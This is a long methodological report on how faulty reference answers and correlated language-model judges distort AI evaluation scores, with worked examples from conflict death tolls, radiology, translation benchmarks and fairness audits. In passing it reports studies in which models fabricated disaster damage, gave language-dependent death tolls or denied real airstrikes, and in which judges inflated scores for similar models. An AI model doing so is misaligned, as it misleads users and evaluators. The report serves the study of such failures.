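System B is an extreme case, but language models share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, across 71 models and 14,042 questions. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link between them.

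Newer studies have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language-model judges repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident mistakes and 86.5% of another's, when independent errors would have produced about half. A verdict could therefore be wrong even when the judge is confident and a second judge agrees.

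Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer keys. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 graduate-level science questions. All four gave the same answer on six questions where the key had a different one, but on inspection only four of these were real shared mistakes. In one, every model made the same assumption about an accelerating object and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

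*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was about 0.65. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. In that test, at least, faulty reference answers were not the main reason the models' errors were correlated.

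Evaluators can look for a judge that makes different mistakes from the system they are testing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. It measured how alike the models write by compressing their replies to unrelated chat prompts, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. Models that wrote less alike also shared fewer wrong answers, even after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the replies were in meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging about −0.2, so a judge that writes differently may still share many of the system's mistakes.

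### When a model supplies the reference answers

Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company, used its answers as the key to score the other models, and compared the results with scores against the real key. Each model-written key inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that wrote it, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones.

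An invented example shows why. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A weaker system repeats 12 of those wrong answers and gets only 4 of the 20 questions right. A stronger system repeats 7 and gets 11 right:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 70 | 90 |
| Undeserved marks | +12 | +7 |
| Lost marks | −4 | −11 |
| Score from the judge | 78 | 86 |

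The judge makes a 20-point gap look like 8 points. Stronger systems lose more points because they are right more often where the judge is wrong.

A judge can even reverse the order of two systems. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models graded written answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Written and multiple-choice questions test models differently, so the gap between 71% and 41% is not an exact measure of how much the judge inflated the score. But all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

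Using several judges and taking a majority vote helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answers were majority votes of 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth, given the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors:

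$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

A panel with the same correlation would never be worth more than 2.6 independent votes, however many judges Kohli added. The nine judges together were right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, they should have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, 9% of their answers were counted as wrong. Some of those answers may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.

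In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

Averages over pairs of judges can also hide how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 missed the same 17 problems, about two and a half times as many as expected from their pairwise correlations. When every judge gives the same wrong answer, no voting rule can correct it. Chen also found that errors in the program used to read the models' answers had shifted one model's measured accuracy by 26 points, so evaluators should rule out such grading errors before blaming the reference.

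### When the experts disagree

A human expert can also score low when the reference answers are uncertain. If one of the two coders in the worked example wrote the key for the high-stakes cases, the other would score only 70%, because that is how often they agree. System A's 66% is close to that human score, but the comparison cannot show whether A or the coders are right.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this as a coin toss. Suppose three of five doctors say that an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the majority's answer becomes the reference. Another doctor like these five has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, so their expected score on such cases is 60%, compared with 50% for a fair coin. On 100 of these X-rays, the doctor would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If nine in ten doctors agreed on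 each X-ray, the chance would be 99%.

They tested the model on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each one for nine conditions, and three other radiologists were scored against the majority label. Those three matched the majority label about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the vote had been three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

The uncertain cases also hid real differences between doctors and AI models. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers:

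| Radiologists behind the reference answer | X-rays | Human accuracy | Gemini 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

Humans led by 5 points on the most disputed X-rays and by 26 points on the undisputed ones. Across the nine conditions, an older version of Gemini appeared better than Gemini 3 on the disputed X-rays, but Gemini 3 was better on the undisputed ones.

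Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the results by how much the experts agree whenever even experts score low. For yes-or-no tasks, they would not draw conclusions from the overall score alone if it is below 80%. They also ask evaluators to report how many experts labelled each case, how many cases are in each group and what share of them are positive. The share of positives can matter a great deal. On the 162 X-rays where all five experts agreed about whether the heart was enlarged, Gemini 3 did much worse than the radiologists at finding enlarged hearts, by a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could have produced most of the gap.

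Splitting the results into disputed and undisputed cases is useful for comparing systems, although experts can still agree on a wrong answer. The undisputed cases may also be the wrong ones to judge a system by. If a hospital wants help with borderline scans, a high score on obvious ones doesn't show whether the system can provide it.

### Poor labels can hide faults and strengths

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. Districts use these ratings in decisions about teachers. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards consistent, but they still agreed poorly. The correlation between two raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across the 13 aspects of teaching they rated.

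Hardy trained language models on lesson transcripts and the raters' scores. On all 13 aspects, the models' ratings correlated better with a human's than another human's did, so by the usual measures they were "super-human". Hardy then estimated how much of the variation in the ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers, rather than differences between lessons, parts of a lesson or raters. For the quality of a teacher's explanations, the figure was 15% for the humans and zero for the models, even though the models had the higher correlation (0.46 against 0.27). Hardy suggests that the models had picked up ways of speaking that tend to go with high scores but are not specific to good explanations. Models trained on people's ratings can also learn any bias the raters share, which would then raise the models' scores when they are compared with those same raters.

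The low correlations may also have made the human ratings look worse than they were. After Hardy allowed for random noise, the scores that different raters gave to different lessons by the same teacher were consistent with the scores all measuring the same thing. Hardy cautions that non-random errors could produce the same result.

A second group of models rated the lessons from written instructions, without training on the raters' scores. Their ratings had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the humans' and tended to be harsher for Black teachers than for white ones. Hardy estimated that adding these ratings to a human's would make the result less reliable. For some aspects of teaching, though, one observer who watched part of two lessons with help from the trained models could be as reliable as two observers who each watched five. Hardy still advises schools not to use either kind of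 model yet, even with a person checking the ratings.

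## Comparing groups when the reference errs more in some than in others

System A was equally accurate on the routine and high-stakes cases but scored 22 points lower on the high-stakes ones. System B was much less accurate on the high-stakes cases but got the same score on both.

Evaluators often want to know whether a system is less accurate for some groups than for others, for example in countries with few journalists, in certain languages or for certain patients. If the reference errs more in some groups than in others, the scores can show a gap in accuracy that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

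### False gaps and hidden gaps

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions with the same true accuracy $a$ in two groups. The reference is wrong at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, independently of the system. Observed accuracy in each group is $a - e(2a-1)$, so the gap between the groups is:

$$(e_2 - e_1)(2a - 1)$$

The false gap in measured accuracy between groups is larger for better systems. If the reference is wrong on 2% of cases in one group and 30% in the other, the gap is 22.4 points for a system that is right 90% of the time in both groups and 28 points for a perfect one.

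The same problem affects medical AI. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that models trained on chest X-rays underdiagnosed patients from historically underserved groups, because the models wrongly reported "no finding" more often for them. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. If doctors had missed disease in some groups, a model that learned to repeat their mistakes would match the test labels and might show no gap between groups. A fair model that detected the missed disease would be marked wrong and would show a gap.

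Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair. They also pointed out that groups can have different error rates even when every label is correct. In one of the datasets, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A single cut-off for all patients will then produce more errors of one kind in some groups than in others.

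Biased labels can also make a system worse if developers use them to tune it. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They deliberately mislabelled some dense images from one make of scanner, which had produced 89% of the dataset, and then chose the model's cut-off to give a 10% false-positive rate. When they chose the cut-off using correct labels, the model found 89.8% of the dense images from that scanner. When they used the biased labels, it found only 51.8%, because many correct detections were counted as false positives and the cut-off became too strict. Both results were measured against the original labels, so the drop was a real loss of accuracy.

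Reference errors can distort a comparison even when they are equally common in both groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, flipped up to 30% of test labels at random and measured the effect on calibration, how well a model's predicted probabilities match what happens. In every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest.

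Translated tests provide some of the clearest evidence of false gaps between languages, because researchers can correct a test and run it again. A mistranslated question can make a correct reference answer wrong in that language only. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. In the German version of one problem, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", which changes the answer. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

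Much of that gap came from number formats. French writers may put 2.000 where English writers put 2,000, and the grading program misread such answers. A better program raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. Some English questions were also faulty, and correcting them raised GPT-5's English score by 2 points. The final gap was 1.2 points, or three questions.

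Some gaps remained after the repairs. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller model, scored 99.6% in English but 81.2% in Swahili. The repairs may also have made the test a little too easy. The team retranslated questions that most strong models had failed, then repeated the process or reworded the question until models could solve it, which could remove some questions that were difficult in French for legitimate reasons.

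Even when gaps between languages are unreliable, the ranking of the systems may still hold. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied five benchmarks machine-translated into 20 European languages. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, after controlling for faults in the English originals and for whether the model could solve the English version. When the team estimated the scores without those errors, the scores changed but the ranking of the systems mostly stayed the same.

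Often nobody knows how much of an accuracy gap between groups is real and how much comes from errors in the reference. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), the average accuracy of twelve models ranged from 53% in Italian to 16% in Swahili. The test included a Chinese question whose translation made the reference answer impossible to reach. The researchers found no reliable automatic way to detect such faults and could not tell how many remained.

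### How reference error changes a slope

Media coverage varies by degree, so an evaluator may want to know how a system's errors change as coverage increases. If the answers are death tolls, it helps to work with logarithms, because a reference that records half the deaths is then off by the same amount whether 20 people died or 2,000.

Let $t$ be the logarithm of the true death toll. The reference is $r = t + u$, where $u$ is the reference error, and the system's answer is $s = t + e$. The evaluator can't see $e$, only the difference between the system's answer and the reference:

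$$s - r = e - u$$

Suppose that for each extra unit of coverage, $X$, the system's error $e$ rises by $b$ on average and the reference error $u$ rises by $d$. The observed slope is then:

$$\text{observed slope} = b - d$$

If the system learned from the same news reports as the reference, it may share a fraction $k$ of the reference error. Its answer is then $t + e + ku$, where $e$ now covers only the errors it makes on its own, and the slopes are:

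$$\text{observed slope} = b + (k-1)d \qquad \text{true slope} = b + kd$$

Now suppose that 100 people die in each of two countries. The reference records 50 of the deaths where coverage is low and 90 where it is high. If the step from low to high coverage is one unit, $d = \ln 0.9 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.59$. Three systems make no errors of their own ($b = 0$) but share different amounts of the reference error:

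| | Answers, low and high coverage | Observed error | True error | Observed slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system ($k = 0$) | 100 and 100 | +100% and +11% | 0% and 0% | −0.59 | 0 |
| Shares half the error ($k = 0.5$) | 71 and 95 | +41% and +5% | −29% and −5% | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Repeats the reference ($k = 1$) | 50 and 90 | 0% and 0% | −50% and −10% | 0 | +0.59 |

The perfect system appears to greatly overstate deaths where coverage is low, and the system that repeats the reference appears perfect everywhere. The system in the middle row could mislead an evaluator most. It appears to overstate deaths in the low-coverage country, so the evaluator might adjust its answers downwards, even though it already misses 29% of the deaths there.

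In every row, the true slope is the observed slope plus $d$. An evaluator who can estimate $d$, for example by checking some references in each group against burial registers, can correct the slope without knowing how much error the system shares. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives a more general version for regression, which also covers measurements that stretch or shrink true differences.

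The logarithm of zero is undefined, so cases where the reference or the system gives no deaths need a separate yes-or-no analysis. A slope of signed errors also shows only whether answers are too high or too low on average. A reference may be right on average but erratic where coverage is low, and this too makes a system look less accurate there. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared difference between answer and reference is:

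$$\text{var}(e) + \text{var}(u)$$

Suppose the system's typical error is 0.3 on the log scale everywhere, while the reference's is 0.1 where coverage is high and 0.6 where it is low. The system's typical error will appear to be 0.32 in the high-coverage group and 0.67 in the low-coverage group.

### Noise in the predictor

The best-known result about measurement error concerns a different problem. Suppose the reference is sound but the evaluator measures coverage badly, perhaps by counting only articles in English. The measured coverage is the true coverage $X$ plus random noise $w$. Noise spreads the countries out along the horizontal axis without changing the system's errors, so the line through them becomes flatter:

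$$\text{observed slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\text{var}(X)}{\text{var}(X) + \text{var}(w)}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. If the variance of true coverage is 3 and the variance of the noise is 1, a true slope of −0.4 will appear to be −0.3. Noise also makes a real relationship harder to detect and a curved one look straighter, as *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains.

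An evaluator who has measured coverage only once can't calculate the variance of the noise. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* suggests taking a plausible range for the variance from earlier research or experts, correcting for noise across that range, and reporting how much the result changes.

VanderWeele and Li warn that differential measurement error can badly mislead people who ignore it because they assume attenuation has made the observed effect smaller than the true one. In the table, the perfect system had a true slope of zero, but reference error made its observed slope steep.

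Even purely random noise doesn't always shrink an effect. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* calls the belief that it does a common misconception, and *Random measurement error* shows with examples from heart disease that noise can shrink an effect, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged once the analysis includes a second variable. Suppose an evaluator adjusts for national income to separate the effect of wealth from that of coverage. If the income figures are inaccurate, the adjustment removes only part of wealth's effect, and the rest can look like an effect of coverage.

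### When the predictor comes from the reference

Evaluators sometimes measure coverage as the number of news articles per recorded attack. The attack count may come from the same database as the reference answers, so a single mistake there can affect both the predictor and the score.

Suppose two countries each have 100 attacks and 200 articles about them. The database lists all 100 attacks in the first country but only 50 in the second. The second country therefore seems to have twice the coverage, with four articles per attack instead of two. If a system correctly answers "100 attacks" for both, it seems to overstate the second country's figure by 100%. The evaluator would conclude that the system exaggerates where coverage is high, although coverage is the same in both countries.

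On the log scale, the measured predictor $X$ is now true coverage minus $u$, and the system's observed error is $e - u$. If $u$ is unrelated to both true coverage and the system's errors, $-u$ is all that the two quantities have in common. Their covariance is therefore the variance of $u$, and the regression has a spurious slope:

$$\frac{\text{cov}(e - u,\ X)}{\text{var}(X)} = \frac{\text{var}(u)}{\text{var}(X)}$$

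If the variance of $u$ is 0.25 and that of $X$ is 1, the slope is 0.25, and a perfect system's answers would seem to rise by about 28% relative to the truth for each unit of $X$. If the database also misses a larger share of attacks where true coverage is low, this biases the slope in the opposite direction. The two biases can partly cancel, so a slope near zero is not evidence that the reference is sound.

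### Forecasting conflict in 22 countries

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) used ACLED's data for both the predictor and the labels. The study spanned 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Nemkova measured coverage as the number of distinct English-language news articles per ACLED event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel.

Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, predicted whether deaths from armed conflict over a 30-day period would exceed 130% of a recent baseline. The labels came from ACLED's figures. In the main test, the models received only the country's name and the dates. The test set had 660 cases, 30 for each country, and 132 of them were escalations.

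Nemkova scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) with recall (the share of escalations that the model predicted). For comparison, the study included a rule that always predicts escalation and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which used figures on recent violence without knowing the country:

| | Up to 2 articles per event | 2 to 10 | More than 10 |
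|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Cases | 210 | 330 | 120 |
| Escalations | 53 (25%) | 74 (22%) | 5 (4%) |
| F1, always predicting escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| F1, Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| F1, GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| F1, logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases in the least-covered countries. GPT-4o never predicted it in the most-covered ones, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concluded that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, probably because of how much news about each country was in their training data.

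ACLED's undercounting doesn't necessarily make the labels wrong. If ACLED records half of a country's deaths in both the baseline and the following month, the ratio between the two periods is still correct. But if the share of deaths it records rises, as in the earlier example of the new phone mast, a month with no real increase in deaths can count as an escalation. If the share falls because fighting drives reporters away, a real escalation can go unlabeled.

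Even when the chance of a death being recorded is constant, it cancels out of a comparison only on average. If 10 people die in each of two periods and each death has a 50% chance of being recorded, the record could easily show 4 deaths and then 6, a rise of 50%.

Undercounting can also put a country in the wrong group. If ACLED recorded only half of the events in a country with three articles per recorded event, the true figure would be 1.5, and the country would belong among the least covered. Nemkova argues that the real coverage gap is probably wider than the measured one, because ACLED misses more events where there are fewer media outlets. That is plausible for the overall range, but individual countries could still be in the wrong group.

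The groups also differ in how much fighting they have. Because the coverage measure divides by the number of events, peaceful countries with some news coverage end up in the top group. Belarus and Poland are in that group, and neither had an escalation in the test set. Ukraine had more articles than any other country but is in the middle group, because it also had the most events.

These differences affect F1 directly. If a share $p$ of cases are escalations, a rule that always predicts escalation has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. Even with perfect labels, it therefore scores 0.403 in the least-covered group and 0.080 in the most-covered one. Recall can make models look best where coverage is worst. In *Invisible Conflicts*, an earlier version of the study, recall was 92% in the least-covered countries and 23% in the most-covered.

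Some of the findings don't depend on the labels. A model that predicts escalation every time cannot tell calm months from violent ones, whatever happened in those 210 cases. But the models had little information to work from. Both were released in 2024, so they could not have seen any news from nearly half of the test months, and the main test gave them none. There is also little evidence about how often GPT-4o misses escalations. The test included only five, so a model that detects up to about half of escalations in the long run could still miss all five by chance.

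The explanation based on media coverage is weaker. Llama's precision and recall for each country show that it also predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Israel, the most-covered country, and in none for Poland or Belarus. Llama seems to be distinguishing countries with a well-known conflict from those without one, more than responding to coverage. GPT-4o's recall varied from 14% in Somalia to 100% in Myanmar, although both are in the least-covered group. Nemkova acknowledges that the study cannot establish a causal effect of training data.

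Nemkova also considers whether poor ACLED data could explain the models' failures in the least-covered countries. The study rejects this because the logistic regression used the same data and had a similar F1 in every group. But similar F1 scores can conceal very different forecasting ability when the groups have different shares of escalations. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

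| | Up to 2 articles per event | 2 to 10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the regression flagged | 117 | 117 | 22 |
| Flagged cases that were escalations | 34 | 39 | 5 |
| Number expected from random flags | 30 | 26 | 1 |

In the least-covered countries, the regression did little better than random guessing, and chance could explain the difference. It did clearly better in the other two groups. Noisy labels in the least-covered countries would produce this pattern, although escalations there may be harder to predict. The regression may also share errors with the labels, since it predicts ACLED's figures from earlier ACLED figures.

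In a further test, the language models also received ACLED event counts for three earlier months. Overall F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. The regression had more recent and more detailed figures, including deaths, so this was not a fair comparison. Much stronger models have since replaced both language models, and the study doesn't show how those would perform.

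### Asking about the same case twice

One way around a bad reference is to keep the case the same and change only the feature under study. If a system gives answers $s_1$ and $s_2$ to two versions of a question, the reference cancels out of the difference:

$$(s_1 - r) - (s_2 - r) = s_1 - s_2$$

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, used this method to study the effect of language. They took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from UCDP's data. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, repeating the question 50 times in each side's language. Its estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of error of 11 and 12 percentage points. The comparison doesn't use UCDP's death tolls, so errors in those tolls cannot explain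 the differences.

Those figures leave out answers in which GPT-3.5 denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Such answers were much more common in the attacker's language, and counting them as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50%. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but GPT-4 showed the same pattern on ten strikes from each conflict.

The method shows that at least one answer must be wrong, but not which one. For the Israeli strikes, GPT-3.5's estimates in both languages were higher than the death tolls in Arabic news reports, so the lower Hebrew figures were closer to the news, though a reader might expect the attacker's language to give the less accurate answer. The news reports matched UCDP's figures, but this is weak confirmation because UCDP relies heavily on the news.

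More recently, *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to satellite images. The researchers asked 27 models whether images from 43 disaster sites showed any damaged buildings, and changed only the place name in the question. When the question named a place with no well-known disaster, the models reported damage in 2.5% of the images of intact buildings. When it named the actual disaster site, they did so in 12.6%. Naming the actual site also increased the share of real damage they detected, from 54.5% to 72.7%.

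Chen and colleagues still needed labels to tell false alarms from correct detections. But they took their images of intact buildings from before each disaster, when it could not yet have caused damage. In ten of the models, more knowledge of a disaster also went with a larger effect. This is useful evidence about how fame affects a system's answers, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone recorded the disasters.

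An evaluator could test conflict forecasts in a similar way, by giving a model the same monthly death figures under different country names. If the forecasts changed, errors in the labels could not be the reason. But the test would measure the effect of everything associated with a country's name, including its politics and history as well as its media coverage. The effect of coverage can't be isolated by experiment, because nobody can repeat a war with more journalists present.

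### Using a second reference

When a comparison depends on real differences between places, a second reference can help if its errors follow a different pattern. Suppose the slope of a system's errors is −0.4 when its answers are scored against a news-based record, which misses more deaths where coverage is low. The slope is +0.1 when the same answers are scored against burial registers, which fell behind in the big cities, where coverage is highest.

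The observed slope is the true slope minus $d$. Since $d$ is positive for the news and negative for the registers, the true slope must be between −0.4 and +0.1. This range includes zero, so the evaluator can't tell whether coverage matters. If both references had produced a slope of −0.4, $d$ would be the same for both. Their errors might not vary with coverage, or both might miss the same deaths in remote areas.

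A second reference also can't help with attacks that neither source recorded. If the records include small attacks in cities but not in remote areas, a test will compare large remote attacks with a mixture of large and small urban ones. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between groups may then be invalid unless evaluators state how cases got into the data. Comparing only attacks of similar size would remove part of the problem.

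### How much error would reverse the finding

Without a second reference, an evaluator can calculate how much the reference's error would have to differ between groups to explain a result. Suppose a system seems to overstate deaths by 60% where coverage is low and by 10% where it is high. If the system is equally accurate in both places, the share of deaths the reference records where coverage is low must be $1.1/1.6$, or about 69%, of the share it records where coverage is high. If it records 90% of deaths in well-covered countries, it would have to record about 62% in poorly covered ones. A gap that large is easy to believe, given that fewer than a third of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008 reached the international news.

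VanderWeele and Li provide a similar rule for yes-or-no outcomes. The scorer marked System A wrong on 34% of the high-stakes cases and 11.6% of the routine ones, a ratio of 2.9. For reference error alone to explain this ratio, the scorer must be at least 2.9 times as likely to mark an answer wrong in the high-stakes cases, either when the answer is truly right or when it is truly wrong. The scorer marks A's correct answers wrong whenever the reference is wrong, which is 30% of the time in the high-stakes cases and 2% in the routine ones. That ratio is 15, well above 2.9, so reference error could explain the whole gap. If the reference error rates had been 4% and 2%, A would still have to be wrong about 1.5 times as often on the high-stakes cases.

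A small differential error can create a false finding. According to VanderWeele and Li, an error ratio of 1.1 is enough to explain an observed ratio of 1.1, whereas a hidden third factor would need a ratio of 1.43 with both the predictor and the outcome. They also advise checking how much error would make the confidence interval include no effect. In a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, women with little social support had 1.51 times the odds of depression during pregnancy (confidence interval 1.03 to 2.22). Depressed women may have under-reported the support they had. Under certain assumptions, under-reporting would have to change the odds of reporting support by a factor of 1.51 to explain the whole finding, but by a factor of only 1.03 to make it statistically insignificant.

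In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied this kind of analysis to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. Its defenders had argued that it was fair because Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. That argument uses rearrest as the reference for reoffending, which is imperfect because the police don't catch everyone. If they catch a smaller share of white offenders than of Black offenders, the error differs by race.

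The team calculated how many white defendants would need to be hidden reoffenders, meaning they reoffended without being arrested, for the tool to fail the fairness test. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed there were no false arrests and the police had caught every Black reoffender. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the tool might fail, depending on their scores. At 7%, it would fail whatever their scores. In a second version of the test, as few as 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make the tool fail if they all scored 8 out of 10.

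The same method can also cast doubt on a finding of unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate risk for white offenders. The apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided arrest.

Whether such figures are realistic depends on the type of crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal policing matters much less there. An evaluator therefore has more reason to trust rearrest as a reference for violent offences than for drug offences.

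Some audits try to estimate from the data alone how label error differs between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes one that looks for suspicious labels in medical images, where the labels are annotators' outlines of an area of interest. In one dataset, the audit estimated label error rates of 13.9% in one group and 27.2% in another. The paper advises treating such figures as warning signs, because the audit works only when the errors look different from real features of the images.

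Sensitivity analysis can also leave very wide ranges. Among white defendants, COMPAS had about a 69% chance of scoring a randomly chosen person who was rearrested higher than one who was not. If 5% of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, the chance of scoring a reoffender higher than a non-reoffender could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. If 12% did, it could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than a coin flip, to 84%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with outside evidence about who avoids arrest, such as surveys in which people report their own offences. An evaluator of an AI system can narrow it with trusted answers from each group. Trusted answers also help when a language-model judge makes different errors on the two systems it is comparing.

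## Scoring against a range or a distribution instead of one number

A death toll is usually an estimate, but most scoring methods treat it as exact. An evaluator can instead use a reference range, a low and a high value with the truth probably between them, or a reference distribution, which gives a probability for each value the truth might have. A system then doesn't lose marks for missing a figure that nobody is sure of. But somebody has to supply the range or distribution, and it can be wrong too.

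### What UCDP's low and high estimates mean

UCDP's low and high estimates look like a ready-made reference range, but Vesco and colleagues warn that they are not confidence bounds. Coders use the low, best and high fields to record several kinds of doubt. In a breakdown of 293,658 events, these were the most common situations:

| Situation | Low | Best | High | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
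| Only one estimate from a trusted source | The estimate | The estimate | The estimate | 76.4% |
| Plausible estimate, but doubts about who was fighting, double counting or a biased source | 0 | 0 | The estimate | 7.2% |
| Trusted sources disagree about a single event | Figure from a source likely to under-report | Lower credible figure | Higher figure from another source | 7.1% |
| One total for several attacks | The total, minus deaths already listed | The same | The same | 4.7% |
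| Unclear whether one person died or was only injured or captured | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.3% |

The first row is the most awkward for an evaluator, because when coders have only one figure, all three estimates are the same and the range has no width, even though the evidence is thin. (A footnote in the same preprint gives a lower share, with the low and best estimates equal in about half of the records.) In the second row, coders may believe that 12 people died but enter a best estimate of 0, because they aren't sure the deaths belong to that conflict. In about 1% of events, the best estimate is above the high estimate, and so outside the range, because coders subtract deaths they have already listed elsewhere.

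Under UCDP's rules, coders also turn words into numbers. They enter 3 when a report mentions "many" deaths, so a recorded 3 often means "three or more", while a recorded 4 is more exact. They enter 24 for "dozens", whereas ACLED's researchers enter 12. A system that matches one of these records will differ from the other by a factor of two, even if both are based on the same newspaper report.

UCDP is conservative by design. At a workshop, its coders said that they often know of more deaths than they can document, and that the true number is generally closer to the high estimate than to the best one. *The uncounted dead* argues that UCDP's rules also favour governments' accounts, most visibly when airstrikes or shelling kill civilians. A range centred on the best estimate will therefore often be too low.

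### How far off the coders think the figures are

To build a reference distribution, Vesco and colleagues surveyed 13 UCDP coders in May and June 2023. The survey listed 19 possible best estimates, from 0 to 100,000 deaths. For each estimate, coders used sliders to show how likely the true number was to fall in each of several intervals, and the researchers rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. For an event recorded as 13 deaths, one coder gave a 64% probability to exactly 13, about 15% to lower numbers and about 21% to higher ones.

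The researchers then looked for a formula that would work for any recorded number. Ordinary bell curves fitted badly, because coders put so much probability on the recorded number itself. The best fit was a mixture. With probability $w$ the truth is exactly the recorded number $r$, and otherwise it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards higher numbers:

$$P(\text{truth} \le x) = w \cdot \mathbf{1}(x \ge r) + (1-w)\, e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}$$

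The term $\mathbf{1}(x \ge r)$ is 1 once $x$ reaches the recorded number and 0 below it. The curve peaks at $\mu$ and its spread is $\beta$. All three parameters depend on the recorded number, and the preprint's coefficients give these distributions:

| Recorded deaths | Average of the distribution | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom | Width in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
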